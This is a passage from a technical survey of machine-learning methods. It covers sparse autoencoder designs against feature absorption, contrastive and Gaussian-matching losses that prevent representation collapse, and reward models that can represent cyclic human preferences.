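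Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction task instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once and add up their errors:

$$\sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the set of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose that on the toy data the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent. If that latent is inactive on a joint sample, the small dictionary's squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.25, even though the full dictionary reconstructs the sample perfectly. Absorption would therefore add 20 to the total error, and each part of this increase comes from a single sample.

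With 40 active latents per activation, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. They also found that Matryoshka used one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK, and explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72%. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger drop in variance explained on Llama-3-8B, from 76.9% to 72.2%. Bussmann and colleagues estimate that Matryoshka takes about 50% longer to train with five nested dictionaries, while Korznikov and colleagues measured a 15% increase.

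The small dictionaries can cause hedging, the merging of correlated features described earlier. On the toy data, a dictionary with one latent reconstructs best if its direction tilts about 6 degrees from the parent towards the child, because the child never occurs alone. Training the larger dictionaries at the same time counteracts this tilt, because they need an untilted parent direction to reconstruct the 80 samples without the child.

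*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines nesting with a penalty on directions. The top-level latents must reconstruct each activation without the lower level, and an extra term pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. This term greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire, whereas OrtSAE's penalty increased it in Jin and colleagues' tests.

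In Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, each latent is a group of several dictionary directions instead of a single one. SASA keeps the few groups that respond most strongly to an activation. Directions inside an active group incur no sparsity penalty, so sparsity no longer favors covering a curved feature with many narrow latents. A separate penalty on the weights shrinks the dimensions that a group does not need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature of $d$ dimensions, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group if the group has at least $d$ directions and the penalty is not too strong.

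On GPT-2, with the same data and training budget for every method, SASA's absorption rate was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for TopK, the best standard SAE. SASA explained slightly less of the variance, 98.9% compared with TopK's 99.3%. In a second comparison, against SAEs that other researchers had trained on twice as many tokens, SASA reduced absorption from 37.2% to 6.6% on GPT-2 but only from 24.0% to 18.3% on Mistral-7B. The Mistral baseline also had 285 active latents to SASA's 80, so the Mistral comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping.

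One SASA group of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons. Earlier researchers had found 35 separate latents in standard SAEs for days, months and years alone. Having a single group makes it easier to detect any reference to time, but its firing does not distinguish Monday from March. That information lies in the position within the group, and Dalili and Mahdavi say they do not yet have interpretable coordinates for it. Similarly, one group could hold both parent and child in the toy data, which would remove the incentive for absorption but leave the child without a unit of its own.

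### Agreement between seeds

Low absorption in one dictionary does not imply that a second run would find the same dictionary, so agreement between seeds must be tested separately. In Choi and colleagues' test, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs were both less consistent between runs than ConSDL.

The published experiments on C²R, OrtSAE and SASA don't establish how consistent the learned latents are across seeds. Jin and colleagues trained five C²R dictionaries with different seeds but used them only to calculate confidence intervals, and didn't report how many latents the dictionaries shared. Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with BatchTopK and found that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no BatchTopK counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had no such counterpart in OrtSAE. Because this comparison is between methods, it doesn't show how much OrtSAE's latents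 vary between seeds.

C²R might make dictionaries from different training runs more similar by favoring one among equally good dictionaries, as an L1 term did for TopK SAEs with massive activations. But C²R's penalty compares samples only within one run.

A test of SASA would need to compare whole subspaces across runs instead of individual decoder directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem determines the subspace that a group learns for an isolated feature, but the directions inside it can rotate freely, so two runs could learn the same subspace and still have different decoder directions. Comparing subspaces could show whether grouping turns the unstable directions that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 into units that recur from run to run.

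## Contrastive and distribution-matching losses

C²R adjusts dictionaries whose reconstruction loss already forces them to carry information about each activation. Many image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called a code or embedding, train without reconstruction or labels. For these encoders, a loss term that compares examples has a more basic purpose, to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code.

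### Collapse

Self-supervised methods typically make two views of each image, such as two random crops, and train the encoder $f$ to give both views similar codes. The simplest loss for this is per-example:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(v_i)-f(v_i')\|^2,$$

where $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the two views of image $i$. An encoder that ignores its input brings every term to zero. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, the codes differ but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Labels and reconstruction both protect against collapse, since a constant code can neither separate classes nor recover the input.

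Some methods avoid collapse without explicitly comparing images, for example by training one copy of the network to match a second, slowly updated copy. Balestriero and LeCun consider such safeguards brittle and poorly understood. The alternative is to add a loss term that depends on how the codes of many images are spread out.

### How InfoNCE spreads the codes

InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, compares each image with others, called negatives. Let $u_i$ and $u_i'$ be the codes of the two views, scaled to length 1, and let $z$ run over the codes of the negatives. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning*, write the loss for one image as

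$$-\ln\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{z}\exp(u_i\cdot z/\tau)}=-\frac{u_i\cdot u_i'}{\tau}+\ln\sum_{z}\exp(u_i\cdot z/\tau).$$

Many implementations also include the matching pair in the sum. The term before the plus sign pulls the two views together. The logarithm is large when the image's code is close to those of other images, so minimising it spreads the population out. The loss pushes each negative away with a weight proportional to its exponential, and the weights have a fixed sum. The push on each negative therefore depends on all the others, which makes the loss coupled. A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the push on the most similar negatives.

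For four images encoded in three dimensions, with $\tau=1$ and the matching pair included in the sum, a collapsed encoder has a loss of $\ln 4=1.39$. Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, prove that for up to $d+1$ images in $d$ dimensions, the loss is lowest when all the codes are equally far apart. For four images, this arrangement is a tetrahedron, and the loss falls to 0.58.

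Contrastive training also secures a ranking property. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, study the loss over the whole population of negatives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{y'}\exp\left(\frac{s(x,y')-s(x,y)}{\tau}\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $y$ is a relevant item for the query $x$, and $y'$ is an irrelevant one. They measure retrieval by the chance that a relevant item outscores an irrelevant one, a version of AUC. The shortfall from the best possible retrieval is at most a constant times the square root of the loss's distance from its minimum. That minimum is over all scoring functions, so the guarantee means little for a network too limited to come near it.

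### Why small batches bias the gradient

Comparing every image with every other at each training step is infeasible, so the negatives usually come from the batch. The average exponential over a random batch is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm curve flattens as its argument grows.

Suppose that 1% of an image's negatives are hard, with an exponential of 99, and the rest have an exponential of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, this takes a difference in similarity of only 0.46. Hard negatives then account for half of the population's total, so they should receive half of the push. Averages over random batches come out differently:

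| Negatives in the batch | Logarithm of the mean exponential | Share of the push on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Whole population | 0.68 | 50% |

With a batch size of ten, 90% of batches contain no hard negative, so all of their push goes to easy negatives. In a batch with one hard negative, that negative receives 92% of the push. The share going to hard negatives cannot exceed 100% in any batch, so the batches that contain them cannot make up for the 90% that have none.

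Yuan and colleagues analyse SimCLR, a well-known method that uses batch negatives. For smooth functions, they bound the average squared gradient of the full loss after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta+\frac{1}{B}.$$

Longer training with smaller steps shrinks every term in the upper bound on the error except $1/B$, which depends only on the batch size $B$. The paper uses this to explain why SimCLR gets worse with small batches. The bound is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the actual error could be smaller than the bound.

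A biased gradient need not change the optimum. Cho and colleagues optimise the codes directly as unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, rather than as a network's outputs. They prove that, for at most $d+1$ images, the loss averaged over every possible batch of a given size has the same minimisers as the full loss, although the two losses differ. At that optimum, the codes of different images are all equally far apart, so there are no hard negatives to underweight.

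This result can fail if training leaves out some batches. With four images, training only on the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give images 1 and 2 opposite codes, and likewise images 3 and 4, but images 1 and 3 could share a code. Real datasets have far more images than dimensions, a case that Cho and colleagues leave mostly open.

The number of negatives also affects generalization. Earlier theoretical bounds worsened as negatives were added, contrary to experience. For $n$ images that share $m$ negatives, Li and colleagues derive an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}+1/\sqrt{n}$, so more negatives help until the number of images limits the error.

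### Large, remembered and chosen batches

The simplest remedy is a large batch. SimCLR used up to 8,192 images per batch, and CLIP, which matches images to captions, used 32,768. The loss compares all pairs in a batch, so memory for the comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

SogCLR, the method of Yuan and colleagues, keeps a running estimate of the average exponential for each training image across steps and uses it in the gradient instead of the current batch's value. In the example above, an accurate estimate would be 1.98. A batch of ten easy negatives would then push on them with a total weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and a batch with one hard negative would push on it with a weight of 5 instead of 0.92. Averaged over batches, hard negatives would receive exactly half of the total weight, as they should.

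With batches of 256 and a linear classifier trained on its learned representations, SogCLR reached 69.4% accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification dataset, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with batches of 8,192. SogCLR's running estimates are slightly out of date because the encoder keeps changing, and its convergence guarantee depends on conditions that keep this error small. Accuracy also depends on factors other than batch negatives, since SwAV, which predicts cluster assignments and uses extra crops of each image, had already reached 75.3% with batches of 256.

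Li and Wu extend the idea to smooth coupled losses generally. Their method stores the latest output for every training example and uses these to calculate the gradient of the full loss with respect to each output in the batch. After each step, it updates only the stored outputs for that batch. They tested small networks on 200 examples. When the task was to match a target table of similarities between outputs, the final loss was 0.0056 above the optimum, almost the same as with exact recalculation. Restricting the loss to each batch left a gap of about 0.19. A larger step size did not fix this because the batch-restricted gradient pointed in a different direction from the full gradient, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.42 at the start of training.

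The convergence proof holds only near a suitable starting point. It also assumes that the parameters can change each output of each example independently, which requires at least as many parameters as there are outputs across all examples. A million images with codes of 256 numbers would require at least 256 million parameters.

*Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduces B3, a method for choosing which examples share a batch. An already trained model ranks the possible negatives for each query. B3 discards the top 30 or 70, depending on the task, because some of them may be correct answers, and links the query to the next 100. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked examples, and each batch combines several groups. On a benchmark of 36 image-and-text tasks, B3 beat random batches by more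 than 14 points at small batch sizes and by more than 2.5 points at a batch size of 1,024.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the difference between the full loss and the batch loss, which tightens when a batch contains the largest exponentials. A tighter bound doesn't make the gradient unbiased. In the example above, a batch of ten that always included one hard negative would give that negative 92% of the push, whereas the full loss would give hard negatives 50%. The gains may therefore come partly from training on harder negatives. Thirukovalluru and colleagues also warn that too many strong negatives reduce performance.

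### Matching the batch to a Gaussian

LeJEPA prevents collapse by pushing the overall distribution of the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same width in every direction. The name refers to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the code of one view from that of another. LeJEPA's loss combines an alignment term, the squared distance between each view's code and the image's average code, with a regulariser called SIGReg.

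SIGReg picks a random direction $a$ and projects the batch's codes $z_1,\dots,z_N$ onto it, which gives one number per image. It then compares these numbers with a standard normal distribution, using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$N\int\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{it\,a\cdot z_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2w(t)\,dt.$$

The average inside the bars is the batch's characteristic function, which completely determines a distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is that of a standard normal. The weight $w$ keeps the integral finite. SIGReg averages the result over, for example, 256 directions and draws new ones at every step. A distribution that is standard normal along every direction must be an isotropic Gaussian. If all codes are equal, the batch's function has magnitude 1 at every $t$, while the target falls to 0.61 at $t=1$ and 0.14 at $t=2$, so the loss heavily penalizes collapse. The computation grows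 only linearly with the batch size.

Balestriero and LeCun choose this target because nobody knows in advance what the codes will be used for. The coefficients of a linear model fitted to the codes have a total variance proportional to the sum of one over the codes' variance in each dimension. For a fixed total variance in the codes, this sum is smallest when every dimension has the same variance. In two dimensions, variances of 1 and 1 give 2, while 1.8 and 0.2 give 5.6. The Gaussian shape comes from a similar analysis of nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, which showed that this shape minimises a measure of error among distributions with the same overall spread. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on LeJEPA codes reached 79%.

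### Codes that score well without being Gaussian

Two critiques appeared in November 2026. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue that SIGReg enforces its target too weakly and that the target itself is too strict.

One experiment tested how well SIGReg enforces a Gaussian distribution by confining batches of 256 codes in 64 dimensions to random 48-dimensional subspaces, then adjusting the codes to minimise SIGReg. The Epps–Pulley test accepted every batch as Gaussian at the 5% significance level, and these batches scored lower than all the genuine Gaussian batches in the comparison. With 32-dimensional subspaces, 90% of batches still passed.

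Using more directions did not help detect codes that occupied only 48 of 64 dimensions, but using a batch of 1,024 did. Das and Chaudhari explain this by comparing two quantities, neither of which depends on the number of directions. The first is how much the variance of the projections differs between directions. When the codes occupy 48 of 64 dimensions, these differences have a variance of about 0.010. The second is the sampling noise in each variance estimate, which is nearly as large with 256 codes, at 0.008, but falls to 0.002 with 1,024.

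These batches are harder to detect than an encoder's would be, because the optimisation arranged all 256 codes jointly, whereas an encoder gives an image the same code whatever else is in the batch. Das and Chaudhari prove that independent samples from a flattened Gaussian have a higher average penalty than samples from an isotropic one, and that the difference grows with batch size. SIGReg therefore opposes flattening, but only weakly in small batches. Their measurements of trained encoders are more direct evidence of failure, since the effective number of dimensions was much smaller than the number available throughout LeJEPA training.

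Their objection to the target concerns the length of the codes. In an isotropic Gaussian, a code's length is independent of its direction. If all views of image $i$ have codes of length $\rho_i$, the alignment term is proportional to

$$\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Take two images with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.3, and lengths of 7 and 9 to divide between them. The sum is 22.8 if the more ambiguous image gets the shorter code and 29.2 if it gets the longer one. Ambiguous images tend to lie in particular directions, between classes, so the alignment term ties length to direction while SIGReg pushes for independence.

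Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the distributions of code lengths and of angles between codes but lets lengths and angles depend on each other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier scored 81.0% with an early version of PolarReg, 80.0% when that version also enforced independence, and 78.9% with SIGReg. The lower score with independence supports their argument, although a third penalty may also be harder to optimise. On full ImageNet, a large encoder trained for 400 epochs with the final version reached 78.8%, against 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA.

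PolarReg's target is still close to isotropic in the ordinary sense. Das and Chaudhari prove that codes with the prescribed lengths and directions have a mean square within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1 along every axis. In 256 dimensions, the mean square is between 0.875 and 1.125.

### Optima that keep nuisance information

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, examines what codes contain under perfect optimisation. Ideally, they would keep what an image's views share, such as the scene, and drop what varies between them, such as the lighting. Xu calls the varying part nuisance and constructs two models in which every global minimiser keeps some of it.

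The smaller model has two scenes, each with two kinds of lighting, and the code is a single number. The lighting is drawn independently for each view, and the two views in a pair show the same scene three quarters of the time. An encoder that ignores lighting can output at most two values, which fit a Gaussian poorly. The four values 1.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.3 fit much better, with the positive values for one scene and the negative ones for the other. With batches of 1,024 and a weight of 0.02 on the Gaussian term, the loss is above 0.417 for every encoder that ignores lighting and below 0.369 for these four values. So every global minimiser distinguishes the lighting in at least one scene. Swapping the two codes within such a scene doesn't change the loss, so the optimum isn't unique, even up to a change of sign.

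The larger model has 513 scenes, codes of 512 dimensions and 512 random signs as nuisance. The codes have enough dimensions to represent every scene, and all eight views of an example show the same scene. Xu also requires exact whitening, meaning that the codes have mean zero, variance 1 in every dimension and no correlations. Two of the scenes make up half the data. If an encoder ignores the nuisance, whitening puts these two scenes at a distance of 1.7 from the origin and the others at about 32, whereas points from a 512-dimensional Gaussian lie near 22.6. The loss is 2.176 for every encoder that ignores the nuisance, but 1.271 for one that outputs the nuisance and ignores the scene.

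Xu proves that every minimiser must keep some nuisance, but the guaranteed amount is small, just over 0.015% of the variance. The larger model also differs from LeJEPA as published, which has no exact whitening constraint and applies SIGReg to each view separately instead of pooling the views. Both models have a finite number of scenes, so a code for the scene alone cannot be exactly Gaussian. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that good views and a Gaussian target remove nuisance, but they don't measure how much nuisance trained encoders keep.

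Some nuisance information is useful for prediction. In another experiment, Xu made the next token depend on both the scene and the nuisance. A whitened JEPA encoder matched the scene more closely than an encoder trained on next-token prediction, but a linear classifier on the JEPA codes predicted the token worse, with a log loss of 0.674 compared with 0.387. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA encoder did slightly better.

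### Contrastive terms in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loss prevents complete collapse, but it treats neighbouring tokens as unrelated. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this favours latents for single words and punctuation over latents for what a passage is about. Their T-SAE reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level latents, which must reconstruct each activation by themselves, as in a Matryoshka SAE. If $z_t^{(i)}$ contains the values of these latents on token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the added loss is

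$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens reversed. The numerator rewards similar values on adjacent tokens. The denominator includes tokens from other texts in the batch, which stops the high-level latents from becoming constant. The remaining 80% of the dictionary has no such constraint.

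Bhalla and colleagues measure how abruptly latents change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Gemma 2 2B, the T-SAE's high-level latents scored 0.10, and the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.15. Over the whole dictionary, the scores were closer (0.13 and 0.14) because the T-SAE's other latents changed more abruptly than the Matryoshka SAE's. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance. Classifiers that read a few T-SAE latents were better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

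The latents also revealed patterns in a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Rejected answers tended to be longer than chosen ones. When one answer was harmful and the other unhelpful, raters consistently preferred the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence.

To test whether the contrast with other texts matters, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss on Pythia-160M with the squared distance between adjacent tokens' latent values, which has a separate term for each pair. Accuracy fell by 7 points for subjects and 10 points for question identity, and the latents became less smooth, while variance explained rose by one point. This suggests that comparing texts helps, but the losses also differ in how they respond to scale. Shrinking all the activations lowers the squared distance but doesn't change the cosine similarity used in the contrastive loss.

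One objection is that many concepts do not persist from one token to the next. A negation or a name may matter at a single position, and a topic can change at the end of a sentence. The unconstrained latents can represent such concepts, but the share of the dictionary reserved for lasting ones is fixed in advance. The results also depend on which tokens are paired. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 positions back, accuracy rose by 11 points for question identity but fell by 10 for parts of speech and by 2 for subjects.

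That pattern suggests the method is limited in how well it can keep one concept on one latent. The loss rewards latents that show which text a token comes from. If two texts in a batch are both about biology, the loss treats them as negatives and pushes their latent values apart, so increasing agreement within a passage can reduce agreement between passages.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the codes that image and video encoders produce for small patches of each video frame. With DINOv2, an image encoder, the correlation between consecutive frames averaged 0.435 for the original codes but only 0.277 for a standard SAE's latents, because TopK could select different latents after a slight change in the picture. Adding a contrastive term that paired the same patch position in consecutive frames raised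 the correlation to 0.299. With a higher weight on that term and a Matryoshka structure, it reached 0.462.

The higher weight reduces reconstruction quality because both objectives have to share the same 64 active latents. Dokme and Vishwanath therefore treat the weight as a setting to choose for each application. Their best contrastive latents classified actions 3.9 points more accurately than the original codes, while training on whole clips took about twice as long as training a standard SAE. A correlation higher than that of the original codes may be appropriate for a latent that tracks a lasting object, but it could also mean that latents stay active after the content has changed. Pairing by position adds to this risk, because the same patch shows something else in the next frame when the camera or an object moves.

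## Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons

Contrastive losses form their own pairs from a batch. Reward models learn from pairs that a person has already compared. As explained earlier, giving each answer a single score rules out preference cycles. Whatever scores A, B and C receive,

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0,$$

so the three differences cannot all be positive. Human preferences don't have to obey this rule.

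### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, with an average loss of $\ln 2=0.693$. A model that could predict the 70% preference in each pair would have an average loss of 0.611.

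More data or a larger network would not close this gap, because it comes from giving each response a single score, not from the loss function. Log loss is proper, so a model with a separate probability for every pair would minimise the same loss by predicting 70%.

An uneven cycle gives a more misleading result. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C, and 0.4 for C over A, which correspond to win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%. In a least-squares fit, each answer's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three:

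$$r_A=\frac{1.0-0.4}{3}=0.2,\qquad r_B=\frac{-1.0+1.0}{3}=0,\qquad r_C=\frac{-1.0+0.4}{3}=-0.2.$$

These scores put A above C, although raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss gives almost the same result, with scores of 0.18, 0 and −0.18. The scores alone don't show that raters prefer the bottom answer to the top one.

### A ranking part and a cyclic part

Subtracting the fitted differences from the log-odds leaves the same remainder for every pair:

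| | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

This is a small case of the Hodge decomposition, which *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) applies to any number of items. The ranking part is the set of score differences closest to the preferences. The cyclic part is the remainder, which is always a combination of three-item cycles. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the full set of preferences. Here they are 0.24 and 1.92, so the preferences are 89% cyclic by this measure.

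The decomposition also shows that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the log-odds around every triangle of items add up to zero. In the example, they add up to 2.4.

Singh and Davidov point out that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C. The raters clearly rank A first, B second and C third, but in a scoring model, A's lead over C must equal the sum of the other two leads. The least-squares fit has leads of 1, 1 and 2. It gets the order right but predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time, when both true figures are 82%.

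Ten answers form 45 pairs, but scores can adjust only nine independent quantities among them. The other 36 belong to the cyclic part. This count does not measure how large the cyclic part is in real data, and its size cannot be measured at all from a dataset with only one comparison per prompt.

### When majorities form cycles

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

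Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no majority vote is tied, a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. To represent them, the model only has to give the higher score to whichever answer the majority prefers, and need not match the size of the majority.

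They then ask how likely a cycle is. With three answers there are six possible rankings, and a simulation over all ways of dividing a population among them found cycles in about 6% of cases. For $n$ answers and at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. This result assumes that each rater independently draws a strict ranking. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and a rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining answers in proportion to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed bounds.

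If three raters each rank answers at random, their majority preferences over any given three answers form a cycle with probability 1 in 18. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%, and with 100 answers it is at least about 85%. But the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1 in 18 however many answers there are. The theorem therefore rules out a reward model that agrees with every majority, but not one that agrees with most of them.

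The result for the Luce model also depends on the panel being finite. Under that model, the chance that a random rater prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. If the weights differ, then with enough raters every majority follows the order of the weights, and the cycles disappear. In the Condorcet paradox, by contrast, the cycle remains however many raters take part, because groups of raters disagree in a cyclic pattern.

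### Noise in human feedback

Random choices by raters also produce cycles. If three answers are equally good and raters decide each comparison by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would look intransitive.

Repeated comparisons can separate noise from a real cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.54. If raters have compared each pair 100 times, the standard error of this sum is about 0.38, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ten comparisons per pair, the standard error is about 1.2, and the evidence is much weaker.

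Most preference datasets contain no such repeats. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied two datasets in which the same person had scored similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of 673 pairs did.

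Some of the variation in ratings looks like noise. One PRISM rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical material clearly different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases, and had constructed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant in another 32%.

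Other inconsistency biases ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters of the same kind would not average this bias out. A reward model could reproduce the bias perfectly, because the distorted ratings still place items on a single scale and so create no preference cycles. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

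These are ratings of single items, so they can't be used to measure how often human comparisons form cycles. Singh and Davidov cite several experiments in which people made intransitive choices, but also work that disputes how common such choices are. If most cycles in preference data are noise, forcing answers onto one scale helps by averaging out the noise. A more flexible model is worth using only if a substantial part of the cyclic component is real.

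### Models that can represent cycles

The most direct alternative is a pairwise model, which takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs the probability that one is better. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 passes through the network, while a reward model needs only ten. The output can also depend on which answer comes first, and checking both orders doubles the number of passes.

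Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduce the General Preference Model (GPM), which needs only one pass per answer. The network gives each answer a vector $v$ instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds of answer $i$ beating answer $j$ are

$$s_{ij}=\langle Rv_i,\,v_j\rangle,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $R$ rotates a vector by 90 degrees. For unit vectors at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, this formula reduces to $\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$. An answer therefore beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it and loses to those behind it.

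If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next with log-odds of $\sin 120°=0.866$, or a probability of 70%, so the model fits the cycle that the reward model could not fit. If all the answers lie within less than half a circle, the preferences among them form a ranking. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of $s_{ij}$, which rules out order effects. Larger versions use several planes, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ dimensions are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among $k$ answers.

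The test used four datasets with cyclic preferences, built from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. In each dataset, the preferences ran in a circle through three criteria, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. The best possible ranking of a three-item cycle gets two of the three comparisons right, so 63% is close to the limit for any reward model, although the paper compares the Bradley-Terry results with random guessing. The test also reused the training dataset with different pairs, so it shows that GPM can represent cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

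GPM also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. A vector may help only by making the network easier to train or more flexible, so these gains don't show that cycles matter in ordinary data.

The benefit for models trained on GPM's preferences is also uncertain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, three rounds of training with GPM gave higher win rates than training with a Bradley-Terry model in all four settings. When the win rates were adjusted for answer length, GPM's were lower than Bradley-Terry's in all four. In one setting, the average answer grew to 3,249 tokens with GPM, compared with 1,969 with Bradley-Terry.

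Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that GPM may be unable to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats all others. In two dimensions, a vector can beat only answers within the half-circle ahead of it, so no fourth vector can beat every answer in a cycle of three answers spaced 120 degrees apart. More dimensions solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with a dominant answer.

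Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the GPM term:

$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j,$$

where $W$ plays the role of $R$. If the three answers in the cycle have a score of 0 and a fourth has a score of 2, the fourth wins at least 73% of the time against each of them, since with vectors of length 1 in a single plane the cyclic term cannot exceed 1. With $d$ planes, the model produces $2d+1$ numbers per answer, still in a single pass. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, it improved on both Bradley-Terry and GPM, by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter model.

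The formula resembles the Hodge decomposition, but training does not guarantee that its two terms match the decomposition's parts. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues fix the vectors' length at 1 and assume they spread evenly in all directions. If the vectors cluster on one side, the second term contains part of the ranking.

This model's training loss is still per-example, with one logistic term for each labelled comparison. Representing cycles required changing the model's output but did not require a loss that couples comparisons.

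### Choosing answers when none is best

Developers use a reward model to train a policy, a language model viewed as a set of probabilities over possible answers. If the only goal is to maximise the score, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. In the uneven cycle, that answer is A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

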